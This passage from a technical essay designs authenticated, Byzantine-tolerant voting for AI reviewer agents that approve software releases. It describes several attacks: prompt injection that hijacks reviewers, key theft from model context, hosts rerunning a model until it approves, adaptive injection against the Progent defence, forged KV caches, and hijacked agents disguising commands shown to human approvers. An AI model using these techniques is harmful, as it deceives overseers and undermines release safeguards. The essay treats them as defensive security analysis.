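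All of this depends on the Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that an attacker who takes over part of it can skip the identity check and admit users with no person behind them, discard a request to revoke an agent and send back a forged acknowledgement, or let agents make contact against the owner's policy. By skipping identity checks and discarding revocation requests, an attacker could fill R's committee with invented reviewers and keep them there.

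Running several copies of the Provider doesn't protect against a copy that gives false answers if the copies are designed only to survive crashes. Laws and colleagues built a version that tolerates false answers, but it handled only about 1% as many of the most common requests per second. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of the original speed, and having agents send it test requests kept about 85%. Both of these methods detect misbehaviour after it has begun, when R may already have published the update. A registry for thousands of agents needs speed, but the slow version would be adequate for R because a list of four reviewers might change only twice a year. Several people could sign each new version of the list by hand.

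### MAGIQ's proof and its cost

*MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) keeps SAGA's registry and its chain from owner to agent but replaces the cryptography, because a large quantum computer could break the signature schemes in common use today. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends deprecating those schemes by 2030 and retiring them after 2035. The threat affects votes as well as secret messages, because an auditor who checks an old approval in 2036 needs some assurance that nobody has since forged it.

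MAGIQ's long-term identity keys use XMSS, a signature scheme built from hash functions. An XMSS key is a large stock of one-time keys, and the signer must track which ones it has used, because using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. Operators routinely copy agents and restore them from backups, so a restored runtime could reuse a one-time key without anyone noticing.

MAGIQ also limits how many messages an agent may send in a session. The agent starts from a seed s₀ and computes s_i = H(s_{i−1}) up to s_n. Its owner signs s_n and the number n. The agent then reveals one value with each message, working backwards from s_{n−1}, and the receiver checks that each value hashes to the one revealed before it. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so only the agent that built the chain can continue it, and it runs out of values after n messages. Each hash also includes the session's identifier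 and the other agent's name, so the agent can't use one chain in two conversations.

The security proof uses universal composability, a framework that compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted party that does the same job perfectly. Let F be that trusted party and π the real protocol. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker 𝒜 on π, there is a simulated attacker S on F such that no outside observer Z can tell the two situations apart:

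EXEC(π, 𝒜, Z) ≈ EXEC(F, S, Z)

An attacker can therefore do no damage to the protocol that it couldn't also do to the ideal version. This guarantee still holds when the protocol runs alongside others, which simpler definitions of security don't ensure. Avizeh and colleagues prove the result separately for registration, permission to make contact, sessions between two agents, and sessions in which one agent coordinates several. In the session proofs, an observer could distinguish the protocol from the ideal version only with something like a forged signature or a valid chain value that the agent had not revealed.

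The theorem assumes that owners and the certificate authority are honest, that the Provider follows the protocol, and that hash functions behave like random functions. It also assumes that the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts. This assumption is common in such proofs but fits R's situation poorly, because B is honest when the review begins and a file it reads may hijack it halfway through.

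Avizeh and colleagues also claim that anyone can attribute each message to the agent that sent it. This looks doubtful for the sessions they specify. The agent that starts a session signs its opening message, but later messages carry only a chain value and a MAC under a key that both agents have. The receiver could therefore copy the chain value from a real message, attach it to text it wrote itself, and compute a matching MAC. R should ask for a signature on the vote itself.

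The table compares the measured costs of the two systems, with ten requests per session.

| Cost | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an agent, on the owner's machine | 0.015 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Registering an agent, at the Provider | 0.213 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| Data sent to set up a session | 2.1 KB | 88.7 KB |
| Computation by the sender per message | 1.44 milliseconds | 0.03 milliseconds |
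| Time added to a task | 0.165 seconds | 0.176 seconds |

The owner spends the 36 seconds only once, to prepare the stock of one-time keys. Even on the fastest task, which took about seven seconds of model time, MAGIQ added only about 2% to the total, so the added time is not a good reason to leave agents unauthenticated.

### Where the signing key is kept

Both architectures assume that honest parties keep their private keys secret. When the system includes a language model, whether a key stays secret depends on where the operator stores it.

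The worst place to keep the signing key is the model's context. A developer might paste it there, for example in the model's instructions, so that the model can pass it to a signing tool, but anything in the context can end up in the output. Laws and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot from June 2025 that let a malicious email extract sensitive data from the assistant's context without the user clicking on anything. Someone who stole B's key this way could vote as B on every later update until the registrar revoked it. The key could also be exposed without an attack, because software often stores the whole context in logs.

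If the runtime holds the key, the model can only request a signature. The runtime builds the vote and fills in the update under review, so even a hijacked model can't copy the key or approve a later update in advance. But many agents can run commands on their own machine, and a model that can open the file where the runtime stores its key can read the key. The signing program should therefore run under a separate account or on another machine.

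Secure hardware protects the key further by generating it inside a chip that never releases it. An intruder who takes over B's machine can use the chip to sign messages but can't copy the key, so the misuse ends when B's operators remove the intruder. Until then, R can't distinguish the intruder's votes from B's.

Some processors can also protect the program that requests the signatures. They run it in a trusted execution environment, a region that the rest of the machine, including its operator, is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program starts, the hardware hashes its code and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for, a process called attestation. The program can include its new public key in the signed statement, and the registrar can enrol the key only if the hash matches the approved runtime. The operator then can't replace the runtime with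 one that signs everything without finding a flaw in the hardware.

### A host that cannot be trusted

Without such protection, the host of agent B's runtime can do almost anything in B's name. It can swap B's model for a cheaper one, change the model's instructions, show it a different file, or skip the model and sign an approval directly. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and that A2A and similar schemes assume an honest host.

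An attested runtime solves only part of the problem, because many agents send their prompts to a model on another company's servers. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) therefore requires a proof for each component of an agent. An Agent Identity Document lists the components, such as the model, the tools and the code that connects them, and the kind of proof required for each. A verifier accepts an output only if the proofs match the document, regardless of who operates the machine.

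Trusted hardware can supply some of the proofs, as can succinct cryptographic proofs, which let a verifier check a computation without repeating it. Grigor and colleagues found a third method, the Web Proof, the most practical for a model that another company serves. A notary vouches for the record of an encrypted exchange between the host and the model's provider, so the host can show that the provider returned a particular answer to a particular prompt without revealing secrets such as its access key. The provider does not need to change anything. A call with a Web Proof typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary one, which would be slow in a long conversation but acceptable for a single vote.

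VET relies on the model's provider behaving as advertised. The host can still delay B's vote, never deliver it, or run B several times and publish only the answer it prefers. Suppose B's model would wrongly approve an update in 10% of runs. A host that runs it 20 times has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ chance of at least one approval, or about 88%, and the approval it picks comes with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this kind of selection and present independence from the host as a goal that VET does not yet reach.

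One defence would be an attested signing program that accepts only the first answer for each update. The program would need memory that the host can't reset. Otherwise, the host could restore an old copy and try again.

### What a key identifies

When people say "B signed", they may mean B's owner, the installation called B, the model B uses or the run that produced the vote. Which of these a key identifies depends on what the registrar checked at enrolment and on who can use the key afterwards.

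| The key identifies | How the system achieves it | What can change while signatures still verify |
|---|---|---|
| An operator | The registrar checks the identity of a person or organisation | The machine, the model and its instructions |
| A deployment | The owner signs the agent's name, address and public key together, as in SAGA and MAGIQ | The model and its instructions |
| A model version | The signer accepts only output with proof that it came from the named model, as VET could supply | The files the model reads, and the model itself if its provider changes it under the same name |
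| One run | An attested runtime generates a key for one review and then destroys it | Nothing within that run, but the host may have discarded earlier ones |

SAGA and MAGIQ identify agents only down to the level of a deployment. If B's team replaces its model, B's votes still verify, even though the registrar may have approved B because the old model did well on test reviews. A registrar can require an agent to enrol again whenever its model or instructions change. Four keys don't guarantee four independent judges, because they may all belong to deployments of one model. Even if each run has its own key, verifying a signature can't establish whether injected text hijacked the model during that run.

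### What agent protocols require

In A2A, the most relevant document is the Agent Card. AG2's *Card Signing* points out that an attacker who alters the card can redirect a client to another address or remove a login requirement. To sign a card, the publisher converts it to a canonical form, with its fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that cards with the same content produce the same bytes. The publisher then signs those bytes and attaches a key identifier and an address from which the client can download the public key. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the official software libraries contain the necessary functions.

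A forger can supply its own key and address, so the client must still decide which publishers to trust. It also needs rules about which algorithms to allow and how to handle revoked keys, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*.

According to the same guide, the specification also makes it optional for publishers to sign their cards, and says that clients should verify signatures when present. AG2 leaves both signing and verifying off until the developer enables them. If a client checks only the cards that have a signature, an attacker can get past it by removing the signature.

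The rules for requests are stricter. *A2A Protocol*, a summary of version 1.0, quotes a requirement that servers authenticate every incoming request using the credentials sent with it. The server may choose an API key, which is a shared secret, or a stronger method such as mutual TLS. The IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an individual proposal without official standing, states that current A2A implementations do not cryptographically verify an agent's identity. The protocol does support signed cards and mutual TLS, so this claim is too strong as a description of A2A itself, but a developer can comply with A2A without using either.

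An OpenAI white paper, which Syros and colleagues used as a starting point for SAGA, recommends that agents have unique, verifiable identities and remain under their users' control throughout their operation. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has the narrower purpose of letting agents cooperate without access to each other's internals. A card can advertise that B reviews code, and its signature can show who published that claim, but the card doesn't entitle B to a vote. R can use the card to find B, but should take B's voting key from the registrar's list.

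## Casting, signing and checking a vote

The registrar's list gives R four public keys, but R and the reviewers still have to agree on what a reviewer signs. An attacker can exploit whatever they leave out. Suppose R is deciding whether to publish version 7.3 of a payments app, and B approves it. B's signed vote might look like this.

| Field | Value in B's vote |
|---|---|
| Voter | reviewer-B |
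| Decision identifier | release-418 (publish to all customers) |
| Round | 2 |
| Proposal | Hash of the update file |
| Evidence | Hash of the test report that B received |
| Choice | approve |
| Expiry | 18:00 UTC, 9 October 2026 |

### The attack that each field prevents

A vote containing only "approve" could be attached to any update, so it must also include the proposal's hash. A version number isn't enough, because someone with access to the build server could wait for B to approve 7.3, compile different code under the same number, and give R the new file with B's genuine vote. If the vote contains the hash, R can hash the file before publishing it and see that the hashes differ.

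The signature must also cover the choice. If B signs only the hash of the update and writes "reject" in an unsigned part of the message, an attacker on the network can change the word to "approve" and the signature will still verify.

The same file can come up in more than one decision. The company may first ask the reviewers whether to give 7.3 to fifty of its own staff, and B may approve because a fault would do little harm there. Without a decision identifier, D could later present that vote as approval for a release to all customers, and the hash would match because the file hasn't changed. R's runtime should therefore create a new identifier for each decision and record the question it refers to.

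Reviewers may also vote more than once on the same decision. Suppose B approves in round 1, A then finds a flaw, and B rejects in round 2. Anyone who kept B's first vote can replay it, and R can't tell which vote came later without round numbers. Round numbers also help prove misconduct, because two different votes from D in one round show that D equivocated. Without the numbers, D could claim to have changed its mind.

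The evidence hash protects B if someone later swaps the report. Suppose D runs the store that holds the test reports and shows B a clean report, although the real one lists three failures. When the release goes wrong, D puts the real report back, and B appears to have approved the update despite the failures. If B's vote contains the hash of the report it was shown, an auditor can see that B received a different file. The hash doesn't establish that any tests ran, so that requires other evidence.

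An attacker who can delay messages can exploit a vote that never expires. Suppose the attacker withholds B's approval in October, leaving the count one short and the decision open. In December, researchers announce a vulnerability in a library that 7.3 uses. The attacker then delivers the vote, and R publishes an update that B would no longer approve. If votes expire after two days, the attacker has only that long to deliver B's vote, provided R's clock is right.

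The voter's name is mostly a safeguard against mistakes elsewhere, since each reviewer already has its own key. If an operator breaks the registrar's rules and runs A and B through one signing service with one key, a vote without a name would verify for both reviewers, and R might count it twice.

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a way to sign the instructions that pass between agents and tools. In its example of a replay attack, someone takes a signed instruction from one session and uses it in another. A sequence number, a timestamp and an identifier for the session's context prevent this, much as the round, expiry and decision identifier prevent B's vote from being reused.

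The signature formula hashes the fields joined end to end. This is probably shorthand, but a programmer who took it literally would introduce a weakness. Decision "release-41" in round "82" would produce the same characters as decision "release-418" in round "2", so a signature on one would also be valid for the other. B's runtime should write the vote in a canonical form that labels and separates the fields.

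### From the model's answer to the release

B's model supplies only the verdict. When R opens a decision, R's runtime sends each reviewer the update, the decision identifier, the round and the deadline. B's runtime hashes the file, puts its contents and the test report into the model's input, and asks for a verdict through a tool that accepts only "approve" or "reject". If the model writes a paragraph approving the update with reservations, the runtime asks again or sends no vote. It shouldn't interpret the paragraph, because B's vote would then depend on prose again.

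The runtime fills in the other fields itself, checks that it hasn't already signed a different vote for this decision and round, signs the record, and sends it to R.

R's checking code contains no language model. It receives a vote v with a signature σ and accepts them only if all of the following hold:

- Verify(pk, v, σ) returns accept, where pk is the key that the registrar's current list gives for the named voter.
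- The decision and round are the ones now open.
- The proposal hash equals the hash that R has just computed from the update file.
- The evidence hash equals the hash of the test report in R's own records.
- The expiry time has not passed.
- R has not already accepted a vote from this voter in this round.

R's software shouldn't just report the result to R's model and let the model decide whether to publish, because an attacker could also write the line "signature valid". Even if the checker correctly reports "signature invalid", text elsewhere in the transcript may lead the model to conclude that the checker has a known fault and that it should publish anyway.

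R's operators should therefore take the publishing credential away from the model and give it to a small program, the gate. When the model requests publication, the gate runs the checks, counts the accepted votes, and rejects the request if there are too few. The gate must also publish the exact bytes it hashed. If it checks the file and then fetches "version 7.3" from the server again, an attacker can swap the file in between.

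### Tests of enforcement outside the model

Security researchers call a gate of this kind an out-of-band defence, because it controls what the agent can do without relying on the model to recognise malicious text. In-band defences, such as filters and extra training, do rely on that recognition. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites twelve in-band defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Other researchers then designed attacks against each one and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Developers had also tested out-of-band defences mainly on fixed sets of attacks, so those good results might not have held up against tailored attacks either.

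Narisetty and colleagues tested one of them, Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and did tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark while reading text that contained planted instructions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completed under the standard attack, averaged over three runs.

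| Application | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Adaptive attacks, Progent | Tasks completed, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |

The banking row is the best evidence for Progent, because successful attacks fell by nine tenths and the agent remained as useful as before. On Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks, so attacks may have succeeded less often partly because it did less of everything. The workspace attacks failed even without a defence, so they contribute only zeros to the overall averages of 25.8%, 4.2% and 2.6%. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

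The adaptive attack targeted Progent's only language-model component, which can add to the list of permitted actions during a task. The planted text described the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorised. On Slack this worked less well than the standard attack, probably because the milder wording was less likely to persuade the agent. The low overall attack success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. On banking, attack success rose by more than the standard deviation reported for either figure, although the researchers dismiss the rise as within one standard deviation. Three runs are too few to tell whether the rise is real. The researchers acknowledge that the study used one weak model and one attack template, had no peer review, and came from a company that builds tools of this kind.

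R's gate has no such model to attack because its rule is fixed in advance. Narisetty and colleagues leave to future work a more serious threat to R, in which the attacker reaches its goal using only permitted actions. An attacker could do this by persuading enough reviewers to approve a harmful update. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. The researchers quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model the company has since replaced. In coding tasks with planted instructions, attacks on it succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. R should therefore limit how often anyone can submit a slightly altered version of a rejected update.

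Rajagopalan and Rao try to restrict what an agent can do after an attacker has hijacked it. In their design every instruction, which they call an authenticated prompt, carries a signature, the user's original request, and a policy with a set A of allowed resources and a set D of denied ones. When B derives a new instruction from R's request, for example to have a helper run the tests, the software computes the new policy as

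A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

where the tool and the organisation each have a policy of their own. An intersection can't be larger than any of its sets and a union can't be smaller, so no chain of instructions gains a permission that the first one lacked. If R's request to B doesn't allow publishing, then nothing B derives from it can publish, whatever B's model has read.

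They protect the agent's history, or authenticated context, with a chain of hashes. After each step the software computes

H_{n+1} = SHA-256(H_n ‖ σ ‖ result)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and σ is the signature on the request for that step. Anyone who later inserts "the user is an administrator" into the history breaks the chain. B's runtime could put the latest hash in the evidence field of its vote, which would then cover everything B's tools returned during the review. But if a tool returns a file containing an injection, the chain faithfully records it as a genuine result.

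Rajagopalan and Rao report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They are withholding the full evaluation until publication, so it isn't clear how many attacks they tried. Rajagopalan also works for the company whose platform they extended. Signatures contribute less to security than the researchers suggest, because a hijacked agent signs its malicious request with a valid key, and only a policy that forbids the request can stop it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee anyone has written the right policy.

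The defence against one category, harmful requests in innocent wording, relies on a model to judge whether an action still fits the user's original request. The paper calls this layer advisory in one table but lists its guarantee as cryptographic in another. "Advisory" is more accurate, because a signature can preserve the original request but can't establish whether a later action fits its meaning.

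### Commit and reveal

When signed votes arrive one at a time, later voters have an advantage, since D can read A's and B's votes before choosing its own. An honest but deferential C may also follow the first two votes, in which case R counts three approvals based on only two judgements.

Commit and reveal makes each reviewer fix its vote before it can see any other. B's runtime picks a random number r of 256 bits and computes

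c = H(v ‖ r)

where v is B's vote. It signs c together with the decision identifier and the round, and sends this commitment to R. Once every reviewer has committed or the deadline has passed, R accepts no more commitments. The reviewers then send their signed votes and random numbers. R hashes each pair and rejects any that doesn't reproduce the commitment it received earlier.

Without r, the commitment wouldn't hide B's choice. D knows every other field of B's vote, so it could hash the vote once with "approve" and once with "reject" and see which result equals c. B must also withhold its signature on v until the reveal, because D could run Verify on both versions. B can't switch votes after committing, because it would need to find a different vote and random number with the same hash.

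The voter's name in v, which seemed redundant earlier, is needed here to stop one agent from copying another's vote. Suppose D submits B's commitment as its own without knowing what it contains. When B reveals its vote and random number, D could send the same ones. R would reject D's copy because v names B.

D can still commit to "approve", watch the others reveal, and then refuse to open its commitment. If R treats an unopened commitment as a missing vote, D can withdraw an approval at the last moment but can't turn a rejection into an approval. R has to adopt this rule before the round begins. If R restarted the round whenever someone failed to reveal, D could force a new vote after any unfavorable result.

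A simulation suggests that hiding votes until everyone has voted improves decisions. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for deciding what a community of agents should accept into a shared knowledge base. The agents exchange structured arguments and then vote, and votes from agents with good reputations count for more. The researchers tested the protocol on seven types of simulated agent in two adverse scenarios. According to a summary by TokenFeed, which puts the number of agents at 100, hiding votes helped more than any other component. It raised precision, presumably the share of accepted contributions that deserved acceptance, by 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points.

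R shouldn't expect a gain of that size. In TokenFeed, the full protocol reached 82.6% precision in the milder scenario, compared with 79.1% for a simple majority vote, and 80.7% compared with 74.0% in the harsher one. If removing concealment lowers precision by more than eight points, the rest of the protocol scores about 74% and 72%, which is worse than a simple majority in both scenarios. Concealment may therefore mainly offset harm that the rest of the protocol does when votes are visible. The result also depends on how readily the simulated agents follow one another, which a simulation's designers have to choose.

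*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, using real language models. In one condition, the agents vote without seeing any other votes, and in the other, they first see who has voted for which answer and why. R's operators could run the same comparison on old updates whose faults they already know.

Even when the votes are hidden, the agents still see the discussion, so a falsehood from D can mislead A, B and C before they commit. R could ask for one round of votes before the discussion and another after it. Only the second would count, but comparing it with the first would show which agents changed their votes.

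### Hidden state passed between models

The evidence hash in B's vote covers a readable file, but some systems also pass information between agents in a form that people can't read. As a language model processes text, each of its layers stores numbers for every token so that it doesn't have to process the text again. These numbers are called keys and values (unrelated to cryptographic keys), and the store is called the KV cache. If two agents run the same model, one can give its cache to the other, which continues as if it had read the text itself.

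*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) is about what happens when an agent's KV cache doesn't match the text sent with it. Several specialist agents each read part of the evidence on a question, then sent a coordinator a short written statement and a KV cache. On 65 questions, coordinators that received the caches answered 33.8% correctly, and those that received only text answered 23.1% correctly. With so few questions, the difference could be chance. The caches totaled about 279 MB per question.

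The researchers then corrupted part of one specialist's cache but left its written statement unchanged. Replacing the cached numbers with random ones, or multiplying them by eight, reduced correct answers from 32.3% to zero. A verifier that read the statements recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, because the statements still looked plausible. A check on the size of the numbers caught all of these attacks. But when the researchers optimised the corruption to do damage while keeping the numbers at a normal size, the check caught none of the 65 altered caches, and accuracy fell to 7.7%.

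A message authentication code worked better. It covers the specialist's identity, the session, the model, a hash of the written statement, a description of the cache's format and a hash of its contents. In a replay of recorded cases, the check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. A working authentication code should get a perfect score. The older records lacked the caches' full contents, so the replay tested the bookkeeping more than the cryptography. In separate tests on actual cache data, the code detected a change to a single number.

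This protects a cache only after an honest specialist has produced it, because a compromised specialist can compute a valid code for a malicious cache. In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) try to close this gap with a watermark, a faint pattern that the sender adds to the cache's numbers and that a verifier with the secret key can detect. They report perfect detection in 1,500 transfers with no false alarms. They also derive the pattern partly from the text the agent was reading, which let them reject 99.8% of caches replayed from other questions.

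Beheshti and Xu's design gives each agent its own watermarking key, so a compromised agent can add a valid watermark to a corrupted cache. Their claim that even a compromised sender can't produce a valid watermark without the secret key doesn't rule this out, because the agent already has its key. They acknowledge the problem in their threat model and say that checks later in the pipeline only partly address it.

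For R, the simplest rule is that reviewers may not share caches. If B's model continues from A's cache and B's vote contains the hash of the test report, the vote suggests that B read the report, when B actually relied on A's reading. B could add the cache's hash to its evidence, but an auditor who opened the cache would find only numbers. Reviewers who read the files themselves may lose some accuracy or speed, but they depend less on one another.

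Brito and Baquero also compared two ways of handling a specialist whose cache fails the check. On the first benchmark, leaving the specialist out gave 33.8% correct answers, and falling back on its written statement gave 18.5%. On a second benchmark the two were about equal. With votes, R should never fall back on text, because if R read B's written opinion whenever B's signature failed, an attacker could damage the signature and then forge the opinion.

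### What the signer saw

Even when reviewers exchange only text, B's runtime may sign something other than what its model judged. People who supervise coding agents already face this problem. The agent asks a person for permission before running a risky command, but it usually writes the description that the person reads. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) lists ways to exploit this. A hijacked agent can describe a harmful command as harmless, encode it, or pad it with harmless text until the dangerous part scrolls out of view. It can also swap the command after the person approves.

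Similar tricks would work on reviewers. D might give B's model the summary "fixes rounding in refunds" while B's runtime hashes an update that does something else. Or an attacker might pad the update until it is too long for B's model, so that the runtime cuts off the end before the model reads it but signs the hash of the whole file.

Weng calls the missing property consent integrity and gives it four conditions. Trusted software must describe the action by examining the action itself, not the agent's account of it. The description must include every fact that matters for security. It must reach the person by a route the agent can't alter. The system may execute only the action the person approved. B's runtime can meet the first condition by building the model's input from the same bytes it hashes, and R's gate meets the last by comparing hashes. If the runtime must omit part of the update,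 it should not offer the model the option to approve.

The second condition can't be met in general, because no program can explain what every file does. Weng therefore asks the software to label anything it can't classify as uninspectable rather than safe. In a test on 1,330 documented ways of abusing ordinary Unix programs, the prototype let 10.0% through without a warning, all of which used programs on its trusted list. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 commands from normal use as uninspectable. A longer trusted list would reduce the warnings but let more abuses through. If software updates were as hard to classify, R would have to refer most releases to a person, who would soon stop reading them carefully.

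The prototype covers only the analysis and the link between approval and execution. It assumes that the agent can't act by any other route or tamper with the approval dialog. Weng also doesn't address whether the person understands an accurate description. B's runtime has the same limit, because it can ensure that the model receives the whole update but not that the model interprets it correctly. The runtime could prompt the model to describe the update before voting and include a hash of that description in the signed record. An auditor could then compare the description with the file.

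### Approvals relayed without signatures

Where agents have no voting keys, a model has to decide how much weight to give C's report that B has approved. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that a Claude agent directing other agents should treat what they send back as information, not as instructions, as it would search results and files. If R's model followed this rule, it would treat C's message as evidence that B may have approved, and C could not give permission on B's behalf.

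The document also covers unverified text in a user's message that is presented as coming from the operator, the business that deployed the model. Claude should be wary of giving this text more trust than it would give the user, but can be less wary if the text asks it to be more cautious. R could likewise wait if C reports that B objects, since it loses little by waiting while it asks B, but it should ask B before publishing if C reports that B approves. An attacker could still delay releases by inventing objections, so R should check an unverified objection rather than count it as a vote to reject.

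This guidance takes effect through training, which makes it an in-band defence. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and even a model that followed it perfectly would have only text to judge by. R's model should ask B over a separate connection if it has one. Otherwise it should leave the release to a person, because R can't recall an update once customers have installed it.

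## Combining signed votes into proof of agreement

So far, R's gate has been the only program that counts votes. This is simple, but if the gate crashes, the company can't publish an urgent fix, and an attacker who takes over the gate can publish anything. The company could instead let every reviewer's runtime count the votes, or run several gates in different places. All the counters then need the same votes, but a Byzantine reviewer can try to send different votes to different counters.

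### Three agents and one liar

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagine an army camped around a city. Its generals must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, although some of them are traitors. The problem reduces to one general at a time. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
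- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

If each general takes a turn as commander and sends the order "use this as my vote", all the loyal generals end up with the same list of votes. They can then apply the same counting rule to it.

Now suppose there are three reviewers, A, B and D. D sends its vote to A and B, who compare what they received. The messages are unsigned, but A and B know who sent each one they receive.

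In one case, D is honest and tells both colleagues that it approves, but B lies and tells A that D said "reject". A must record an approval, because D is honest. In another case, D lies by telling A "approve" and B "reject", and B truthfully tells A what it heard. A receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so it must record an approval in both. By the same reasoning, B must always record what D told it directly, which in the second case is a rejection, so the two honest reviewers disagree about how D voted.

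Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often go wrong in this field, and they refer readers to a rigorous proof. They also extend the result to larger groups. If some method let 3f agents tolerate f liars, three agents could each simulate f of those agents and tolerate one liar, which is impossible. Approximate agreement, such as getting the generals to attack within ten minutes of one another, is just as hard as exact agreement.

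Adding a fourth reviewer solves the problem. D sends its vote to A, B and C, each of them tells the other two what it heard, and each takes the majority of its three reports. If D tells A and B "approve" and C "reject", all three end up with the same reports and record an approval. If D is honest and C lies, A still records D's true vote because D's message and B's report outnumber C's false one. But handling more liars requires further rounds, in which agents report what others reported. With ten agents and three liars, the method can take 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to settle one agent's vote.

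### What signatures change

When B relays D's vote to A, A has to trust B's report unless D signed the vote. If D must sign its vote, B has to show A the signed copy.

When D is honest, B cannot show a rejection signed by D, so A ignores B's claim that D sent one. When D is the liar, A and B each end up with both an approval and a rejection signed by D. Only D could have signed both, so the two reviewers know that D equivocated. They then reach agreement by applying a rule fixed in advance, such as treating D's vote as missing.

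Comparing votes once is not enough if dishonest reviewers cooperate. The lecture notes *The Dolev-Strong Protocol* (Roughgarden, 2021) give an example that carries over easily to R's committee. Suppose C and D are Byzantine. D sends A a signed approval and B a signed rejection, and gives C copies of both. C then passes the approval to A and the rejection to B. If the honest reviewers go by the majority of reports about D's vote, A counts two reports of "approve" against B's one of "reject", while B counts two of "reject" against A's one of "approve". They disagree even though every signature is valid. Both have proof that D signed contradictory votes, but the majority rule doesn't use it.

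### The Dolev-Strong protocol

In 1983, Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong published a protocol that uses this proof. It tolerates any number f of Byzantine agents, provided every agent knows f beforehand. One agent, the sender, reports its vote as follows.

1. In round 1, the sender signs its vote and sends it to everyone.
2. At the end of round k, an agent accepts a vote only if the message carries the signatures of at least k different agents, with the sender's first and the recipient's own not among them. The first time an agent accepts a particular vote, it adds its signature and sends the longer chain to everyone in the next round.
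3. After round f + 1, an agent that has accepted exactly one vote records it. An agent that has accepted none, or more than one, records a default such as "no vote".

The required number of signatures has to grow each round because otherwise a liar could get one agent to accept a vote too late to pass it on. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a research blog, shows this with a simpler two-round protocol where one signature is always enough. D sends nothing in round 1, then sends its approval to A alone in round 2. A accepts it but has no time left to tell B and C, who record no vote. Under the Dolev-Strong rule, A rejects the late message because it has only one signature and round 2 requires two.

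If C and D are both Byzantine, f is 2 and the protocol runs for three rounds. C and D can prepare a chain with both their signatures and hold it until round 3, but by then A requires three signatures. The third must come from an honest agent, which would already have sent the vote to everyone. If A accepts a vote in an earlier round, it still has time to pass it on. Any vote that one honest agent accepts therefore reaches all of them.

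An honest agent needs to forward at most two different votes from one sender, because two are enough to prove that the sender equivocated. This limits the traffic for one sender's vote to roughly n²f signatures. The protocol takes f + 1 rounds, and no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer.

The protocol ensures that honest agents agree on what D sent, no matter how many other agents lie. But as Roughgarden points out, an outsider who asks the agents for the result can't tell whom to believe once half of them are lying, so this guarantee is less useful than it sounds.

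The protocol also depends on timing, because an agent can tell that a round is over only if it knows the longest a message can take and all the agents' clocks nearly agree. In Lamport and colleagues' signed protocol, an agent waits for a message with k signatures until T₀ + k(μ + τ), where T₀ is the starting time, μ is the maximum time to produce and deliver a message, and τ is the maximum difference between clocks. If μ is ten seconds and τ is one second, the agent waits until 22 seconds after the start for a message with two signatures.

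B's model might take ten seconds to review one update and ten minutes to review another, so the runtimes should start the protocol only when the verdicts are ready. Signing and forwarding don't require a model, so a limit of a few seconds is realistic most of the time, although an attacker who controls the network can still delay messages past it.

Even when every message arrives on time, the auditor can't tell from a chain of signatures when it arrived. This matters because a chain of two signatures is valid in round 2 but invalid in round 3. Decentralized Thoughts notes that a server can't prove to a client when it received a message. R therefore needs evidence whose validity doesn't depend on when it arrives.

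### When messages can be late

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), studied networks that are reliable only some of the time. In one version, a limit on message delay exists but nobody knows it. In the other, the agents know the limit, but it applies only after some unknown moment. Before then, messages may arrive late or not at all.

The table gives the fewest agents that can reach consensus despite f faulty ones.

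| Type of fault | Messages always arrive within a known time | Messages eventually start arriving in time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents crash | No minimum: any number may fail | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine agents, with signatures | No minimum: any number may fail | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine agents, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that even one crash can prevent agreement when there is no limit on message delay. Surprisingly, when messages can be late, agents that sign their messages still need a group of 3f + 1 to tolerate f faulty members. With one faulty reviewer, signatures remove the need for a fourth reviewer only if messages always arrive on time.

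To see why, return to A, B and D, and suppose some protocol lets them tolerate one Byzantine reviewer. Consider three situations:

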